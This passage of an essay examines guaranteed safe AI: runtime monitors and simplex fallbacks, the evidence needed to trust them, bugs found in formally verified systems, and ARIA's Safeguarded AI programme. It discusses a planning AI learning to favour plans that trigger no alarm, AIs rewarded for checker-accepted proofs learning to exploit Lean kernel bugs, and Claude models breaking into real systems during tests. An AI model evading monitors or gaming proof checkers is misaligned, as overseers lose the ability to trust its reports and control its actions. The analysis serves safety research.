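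The third step assumes an accurate model. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this too demanding, since ordinary control theory assumes the same. For guaranteed safe AI, however, the model's accuracy is the point in dispute. Simplex protects very well against a bad controller, but it protects against a bad model only if the switch and the backup rely on weaker assumptions than the AI does. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the backup has a more restricted specification and its own world model, with weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

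### Authorising the AI for a short period

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making the AI pass verification again after a short period, and the water tank shows why this helps. A 10% error in an inflow of half a litre per second adds up to 0.1 litres over two seconds. Over an hour without a new measurement, it adds up to 180 litres, more than the tank can hold. A new measurement removes the accumulated uncertainty, so a proof that covers only the next two seconds can tolerate a much cruder model.

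The black-box simplex is an extreme case, because each authorisation lasts for one command. Ammann cites it as a reason not to worry if proofs are practical only over short periods. The verifier only has to show that the backup can still recover after the AI's next step or two, not that the AI will stay safe indefinitely.

Renewal by itself does not catch a mistake in the model. If the modellers left out a way for a chemical to leak, the AI will pass verification against the same model every hour while the chemical leaks. Expiry makes someone re-examine the model only if renewal includes new evidence about it, such as an inspection or a reading from a different sensor.

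### What monitoring does to the risk

A cautious assessor supposes that every violation causes harm unless the monitor catches it in time and the fallback then works. This gives

harm per hour ≤ violations per hour × (chance of a missed or late alarm + chance that the fallback fails).

With one violation in 10,000 hours and a 1% chance of each kind of failure, the risk is 10⁻⁴ × 0.02, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Monitoring reduces the risk to a fiftieth of the violation rate, but it is still about 1.75% per year, some 17,500 times the tolerance of one in a million.

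Each factor in the formula is much larger than the product, and therefore easier to test. Developers can test the alarm and the fallback by deliberately causing violations. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), for example, researchers injected faults into a path-following robot, and a simplex design kept it safe. For self-driving cars, *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes separate indicators for the two steps, such as how often the car fails to detect snowfall and how often its emergency manoeuvre succeeds.

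By the 3/T rule and its equivalent for trials, a single system would need the following evidence, with no failures, for 95% confidence in each factor:

| Factor | For a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour | For a risk of one in a million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 10⁻⁴ per hour: 30,000 hours | 10⁻⁶ per hour: 3 million hours |
| Missed or late alarm | 1%: 300 staged violations | 0.0057%: 53,000 staged violations |
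| Failed fallback | 1%: 300 takeovers | 0.0057%: 53,000 takeovers |

An ordinary test programme could meet the figures in the second column. Those in the third are demanding but not unreasonable. A thousand units would complete three million hours in about four months, and 53,000 trials is close to the number of tests that ONR mentions for nuclear software. Direct testing would take about 26 billion hours.

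Two of the assumptions behind this saving can't be tested in the same way. The hours in the first row have to be free of violations, but an hour without an alarm may still contain a violation that the monitor can't detect. Someone has to check the hours against an independent record. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives the example of a large American field trial of vehicle warning systems, in which researchers used video and vehicle data to find missed alerts as well as false ones.

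The other assumption is that staged violations resemble natural ones. If one natural violation in a hundred is of a kind that nobody thought to stage and the monitor can't detect, the chance of a missed alarm is at least 1%, however many trials the monitor passes. The third column holds only if such violations make up less than about one in 17,500 natural violations. Engineers may be able to argue this for a valve, which can fail in only a few ways. This is much harder to argue for the surroundings of an AI that acts in the wider world, where the most worrying violations are the ones nobody has imagined.

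The formula also leaves out false alarms, which can cause harm when the fallback is risky. If a car makes one unnecessary emergency stop every 1,000 hours, and one in a thousand of those stops causes a crash, false alarms add 10⁻⁶ crashes per hour to the risk from real violations, increasing it by half.

### How well recent monitors perform

Most recent experiments have tested whether a monitor can predict that a robot or software agent will fail at its task. Such predictions are easier to score than judgments about whether a world model still holds, but both involve a trade-off between missed failures and false alarms.

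*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that watches a software agent for signs that it is repeating itself without making progress. At its strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At a more balanced setting, it caught 85.2%, and about one alarm in seven was false. *ProbGuard* (2025) predicts whether an AI agent is about to break a safety rule, and its results depended heavily on the alarm threshold. It flagged none of the safe runs at one setting, 75% at a more sensitive one and all of them at a still more sensitive one.

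These missed-failure rates are far above the 1% in the calculation. A monitor based on a precise physical model, as in ModelPlex, should do better than one trained on examples of failure, but the water-tank simulations show that sensor error alone can raise the rate of wrong verdicts to several per cent.

Detecting an error also helps only if the system can still recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) examined whether an alarm could have helped simulated robots. They saved the robots' states at intervals, then restarted from each saved point to see whether the task could still succeed. In 14 of one set of 66 failed attempts, the robot had a reasonable chance of success from at least one saved point by simply continuing. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre as a second option raised the number to 34. In the other 32, neither response gave the robot a reasonable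 chance from any point they checked. In some other conditions, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms a user could tolerate if each alarm meant restarting the task. Even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it also stopped more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. One real monitor, which its designers had tuned for a 5% false-alarm rate, was worse than no monitor. This limit is based on lost time, and an operator would accept many more false alarms to prevent a disaster. But operators who put up with frequent false alarms for years without an accident will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive.

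Published scores can make a monitor look better than it is. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines average detection time over only the failures the monitor caught, so a monitor could miss most failures and still appear fast. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that when an intervention prevents a failure, the absence of the failure doesn't show that the alarm was false. Testers need an independent way to find out what would have happened without the intervention.

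### Violations that an alarm can't put right

An alarm can come too late, as with the vehicle that assumes a friction of at least 0.3. With 20 clear metres ahead, it travels at 39 km/h. A monitor can measure friction well only when the tyres are under load, so it may detect ice only when the vehicle brakes for an obstacle. At a friction of 0.1, the vehicle needs about 60 metres to stop. The alarm is correct, but the fallback is to brake hard, which depends on the same friction.

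Designers could give the backup a more cautious model that allows for ice. But a backup that assumes a friction of 0.1 can guarantee a stop within 20 metres only if the vehicle is travelling at 23 km/h or less. To stay recoverable, the AI would have to drive that slowly all the time, and would no longer benefit from the less cautious model. Monitoring allows higher speeds only when there is an earlier sign of the violation, such as a temperature near freezing. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) adds that the system must both detect a change and work out what it means for safe operation.

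Mitsch and Platzer (2018) distinguish bad commands from physical deviations. A bad command is recoverable if the monitor replaces it before it takes effect. A physical deviation is recoverable only if the fallback steps in where the deviation begins, but a monitor detects the deviation from its effects. They observe that there is "no way of reverting time and trying something else". If an AI releases an organism or publishes a dangerous recipe, a later alarm can at best prevent a repeat. Only a check beforehand could have helped, and that check relies on the world model.

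Some systems also have no safe state to return to, unlike a car, which can pull over, or a DNA synthesiser, which can stop. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that fast fixed-wing aircraft could fly in separate circles until a human intervenes, but only while their fuel lasts. For a power grid or a hospital's supply of drugs, shutting down may be the harm that the specification was meant to prevent.

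Other violations never appear in the monitor's data. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that even an ideal monitor can get the risk wrong, because it receives observations rather than the true state of the system. This problem is worse with an AI that plans. If alarms interrupt its work and it learns from experience, it will come to favor plans that set off no alarm, including plans whose errors affect only things that nobody measures. A 1% miss rate for random faults is therefore weak evidence of how often the monitor would miss the faults such an AI would tend to cause.

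As with two-channel systems, a monitor protects best when it shares as little as possible with what it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) suggests, for instance, using different algorithms or kinds of sensor. The AI is also less likely to learn to avoid alarms if it never sees the monitor's readings. But the monitor would still watch only the quantities that someone decided to measure.

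## What verified systems and pilot projects have shown

A proof, like a monitor, covers only what its designers thought to include. Guaranteed safe AI has no track record yet, so the closest evidence comes from verified software. When such software fails, the mistake may be in the proof, the specification or the model of the program's surroundings, meaning its hardware, operating system and network.

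### Bugs just outside the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each consists of several computers that share data over a network, and each came with a machine-checked proof that its protocol, the rules for sharing that data, works correctly. Code review and testing uncovered 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, some gave users wrong results, and some undermined the verification itself.

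None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols, although the team's search, which lasted more than eight months, covered them too. Faria (2017) quoted this finding on a system-safety mailing list, concerned that the number of bugs alone might mislead other engineers. Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the thin unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, gives an example of a specification that requires too little. If it doesn't require a server to carry out each request at most once, a server that processes the same payment twice still meets it.

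Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, allow a direct comparison between verified and unverified software. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found over three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

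One of these compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. Most of its early errors were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not cover. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code, even after about six years of processor time. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Yang and colleagues' remark that CompCert had none of the middle-stage bugs they had found in all the other compilers.

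Csmith also found a mistake in CompCert's formal model of one family of processors. The model left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could generate an instruction that the processor didn't have. The next program in the chain rejected it. Later, after the developers added a larger type of integer, Csmith found cases in which the compiler stopped without producing code, according to a developer's comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code. For a system that has to keep running, though, stopping could be dangerous.

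A recent case has the same pattern. lean-zip is a file-compression program written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of it. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, so the project also needs proofs about the compression format.)

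In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) removed the theorems and documentation from the verified code and had an AI agent attack it without telling the agent it had been verified. In 105 million test runs over a weekend, the agent found no memory errors in that code. By the 3/T rule, such errors should occur in at most about three of every 100 million runs on similar inputs.

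The agent did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part that opens archives believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A file of 156 bytes could claim to hold several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24. If n is close to the largest number a 64-bit computer can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number, so the runtime could reserve 23 bytes and then try to read vastly more into them.

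The second bug affected every version of Lean until April 2026, when *Lean 4.29.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) listed a fix. The lean-zip proofs assumed a correct runtime, as every proof about a Lean program does.

### A true theorem about Wi-Fi

WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks came to use, begins each connection with a four-message exchange that gives both sides a fresh encryption key. In 2005, researchers proved that the exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side verify the other's identity.

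Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without contradicting either result. An attacker within radio range could replay the third message, which made the victim's device reinstall its key and reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key. The device then encrypted new data in the same way as old data, and the attacker could compare the two to decrypt some of it. Vanhoef had noticed the possibility while reading source code for a different paper, when he wondered what would happen if one function ran twice.

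The attacker never learned the key, so the theorem remained true. The specification didn't cover when a device should install the key, or how often. Checking the proof would not have revealed this omission, and twelve years of public use didn't reveal it either.

### Hardware that departs from its model

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that keeps other programs apart. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what the specification requires. Later proofs established that programs running on it cannot read each other's data without permission. These results assume that the processor behaves as its formal description says, and they exclude information that leaks through timing.

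In January 2018, security researchers disclosed two flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, in most fast processors. To save time, these processors carry out some instructions before they know whether the program is allowed to run them. They discard the results of forbidden instructions, but these leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A program can recover secret data from those traces by timing its own reads. seL4's developers had to add a defence against Meltdown on affected Intel processors.

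The developers had stated openly that the proofs excluded timing, so anyone could see where to look for trouble. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this benefit from a written model. But users could not tell from the exclusion how large the leak was, and it took years for anyone to find it.

seL4 has otherwise done very well. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA that put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles. Specialists then made sustained attempts to break in, and the components held up, even on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

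Rowhammer is a worse problem for proof because it breaks the assumption, which almost every program needs, that memory returns whatever the program last stored there. Memory chips hold each bit as a small electric charge, and reading one row of a chip slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. In 2014, researchers tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and flipped bits in 110 of the modules by reading the same rows repeatedly, in some cases with only 139,000 reads. The next year, a team at Google used the effect to take control of a computer.

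Tests of memory under ordinary programs would have shown a very low error rate, but that rate would have been useless for predicting what a hostile program could do. A planning AI poses the same problem because it chooses which situations arise, and attackers have already exploited this problem in memory.

Chip makers have used formal verification heavily since the 1990s, when a division bug forced Intel to replace Pentium processors. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro observes that they have mainly verified the digital logic, which leaves chips open to attacks that exploit their physical behaviour. Omohundro adds that memory becomes more vulnerable to Rowhammer as it gets denser, and that attackers have found ways around the fixes so far. The proposed remedy is a model that includes the chip's electromagnetic behaviour. Engineers could use it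 to work out every dangerous pattern of reads and translate programs into equivalent ones that avoid those patterns. The model would need a bound on how strongly one row of memory can disturb another, and that bound would have to hold for every chip that leaves the factory.

People can also be wrong about much simpler features of a system's surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because the testers had told them they were in a simulation, when a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

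### False theorems that a computer accepted

Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce mistakes in proofs, and computer checking has done so. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote the proof. But the kernel can have bugs too, and people using AI found several in the summer of 2026.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem. Three days after the fix was released, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple process on whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a slightly out-of-date version of nanoda, a checker that a different programmer wrote in a different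 language.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the two checkers accepted the proof because of unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of a certain kind of definition. The other checker, nanoda, did inspect that part, but a fault let through the particular expression the proof placed there. Gopinathan traced the kernel bug three days after the disproof appeared, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

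Triggering the bug required sending a definition straight to the kernel, past the checks a normal proof goes through, so an honest mathematician would be very unlikely to trigger it. But The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the bug could be exploited even when proofs were checked with the tool Lean recommends for untrusted sources. According to a security notice from Openwall (2026), de Moura commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs.

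In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). This time the kernel was sound, and the fault was in a function that cuts up text.

Using several checkers helps because a false proof has to get past all of them. They can still fail together, as separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The Lean Language Reference describes another kernel bug that let through a bogus proof, which nanoda also accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers copied that part of the design from the official kernel.

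*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026) describes a bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins $256 for charity if, within a year, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that attracts expert attention but takes at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Thomas also expects more bugs, but thinks the many ways of inspecting a Lean proof will make any cheat easy to spot. Both worry that an AI rewarded during training for proofs that Lean accepts might learn to exploit Lean's bugs instead of proving theorems.

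A false certificate that a controller is safe would probably draw much less suspicion than a false disproof of a famous conjecture, because people would expect the controller to be safe. Errors in checkers are still the easiest of the three kinds of failure to fix. Developers can run several up-to-date checkers, and they can verify the checkers themselves, as some are now trying to do. A checker is a fixed piece of software that anyone can examine for errors, whereas an error in a world model may depend on something nobody has observed.

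### What no one has counted

In these cases, the verified parts had far fewer bugs than ordinary software, and most of the failures came from assumptions in the proof. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often this happens, and called it an important missed opportunity that decades of experience had gone undocumented. They were astonished that even users of IEC 61508, a leading safety standard, couldn't agree on what following its recommended practices establishes about a system's reliability.

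Fonseca and colleagues' study comes closest to a sample. All three protocols appeared to be free of faults, so by a rough calculation with the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, the expected probability that the next such protocol is also free of faults is four in five. None of the three complete systems was free of faults, and the same reasoning gives a probability of one in five that the next complete system will be.

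Three research prototypes are far too few for either figure to be reliable, and engineers would have built a safety-critical system more carefully. The difference between the figures is more informative, because an assessor who judged the systems by the record of their proofs would have been badly overconfident.

We can't estimate a failure rate from the published cases because nobody knows how many verified systems they were drawn from. Researchers can publish a paper when they break a famous verified system, but one that runs for ten years without trouble gets no attention, so the cases may make verification look worse than it is. On the other hand, WPA2's flaw went unnoticed for twelve years, and other systems may have flaws that nobody has found yet.

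The verified systems on record also operate in surroundings that are fairly easy to model. People design processors, memory chips and networks to behave in a specified way, yet engineers still left out timing, repeated messages and the electrical effect of one memory row on the next. Hospitals, ecosystems and crowds have no specification, so people modeling them have more opportunities to leave something out.

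### Cheaper proofs

For most of its history, formal verification took too much work for ordinary projects. The original proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that lean-zip took about two months, during which Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, ran around 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The two projects are too different for an exact comparison, but lean-zip clearly took far less human effort.

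In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI's success rate at verifying programs on a test set rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a language built for verification, and on 27% in Lean. Tegmark's team was using the method on the messaging app Signal. The proofs can be hard to follow, but the program that checks them needs only about 300 lines of code.

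Finding a proof is becoming a much smaller obstacle to guaranteed safe AI than it was when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper. The clearest sign is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

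The other obstacles remain. A safety theorem is true or false relative to a world model that may itself run to millions of lines, and somebody has to judge whether those lines describe the world. The Riemann hypothesis is a short statement about numbers, so a proof of it needs no such judgment once the checkers accept it. In the thesis, Ammann accepts that safety proofs depend on human judgment and argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit with particular care.

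If an AI has a 1% chance of a dangerous design error and a 0.1% chance of a dangerous error in its world model, a perfect proof removes the first risk and cuts the total from about 1.1% to 0.1%. Any further reduction requires a more accurate world model.

The same arithmetic applies to Dickson's example of the Perseverance rover. The tool that checked its landing computer explores every state the design can reach from any legal input. But by Dickson's figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate of Mars missions only from about 50% to about 40%. A proof about the computer doesn't strengthen hardware such as the parachute, and it doesn't cover inputs that the engineers ruled out as illegal.

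Proofs that take little time and labor can still help indirectly with errors in the model. A developer can verify the same controller against a hundred rival models and deploy it only if it is safe in all of them. The developer can also make a model more cautious whenever someone finds an omission and repeat the proof the same day. When a proof took years, engineers had good reason to leave the model alone once they had finished. Checking rival models protects only against errors that at least one of them avoids, so somebody still has to think of the right possibility.

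### ARIA changes direction

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed and initially ran it. Its original aim, set out in a thesis from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the planned applications included energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. A non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million to develop the machine learning.

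ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to soon have many of the capabilities the specialised team was meant to develop, and thought the selection would more likely than not have ended without a winner. ARIA moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as a first demonstration, for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control depend on.

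ARIA then dropped the planned second round of physical applications. That round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The agency explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI's rapid advance had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Teams from the first round could finish their work. One had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of the chain.

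Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as an adviser, and published the new thesis in May 2026. It also attributes the change to timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. AI is making cyberattacks easier, and DARPA's project has shown that verified software can resist them. ARIA has also named microelectronics as a likely early focus. It has put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

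These reasons do not include world models proving too hard to build or validate, so the change of direction is not evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. Dalrymple does argue that the programme needs results sooner because there is less time before AI transforms society, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology than elsewhere. This is close to the statistical problem, since evidence about a power grid accumulates only as fast as the grid operates.

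The programme will therefore first gather evidence where models are easiest to justify. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices as they mature. For scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, the thesis no longer aims at certified autonomous control and suggests that verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". Consistency is worth checking, but a fully consistent climate model can still be wrong about the climate, just as the AI-written game models that passed their audits were wrong about the games.

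### A bet on a lock

A much smaller test of physical guarantees is nearly over. In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro listed projects that could demonstrate provable safety, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called this a "beautifully compact crux" for the approach and offered to bet that nobody would attempt it, or that any attempt would fail. A supporter of the approach accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

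The proposal needs a definition of picking, which is harder to write than it seems. One commenter asked whether the definition would include an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth. Omohundro would like to rule out such devices too, by separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that a picker can't learn anything about the right key from the parts within reach. Another commenter thought that finding a sound definition was a large part of the problem, and that the two sides should leave it to an arbiter.

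Under the terms they discussed, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless someone has formally verified a lock design against mechanical picking and built at least three locks to that design. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock must be able to study it beforehand. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if a credible attempt succeeds, and the supporter wins if credible attempts, such as those in an open challenge at a hacking conference, fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each side gives half its stake to charity.

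The supporter has not conceded, but has since put the chance of winning below 10%, around the one in eleven at which those stakes break even. The supporter's reason was that no relevant project combining software and physical hardware had started in the previous six months. If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will show how little effort has gone into even a simple physical guarantee, but not whether a verified lock could keep an expert out.
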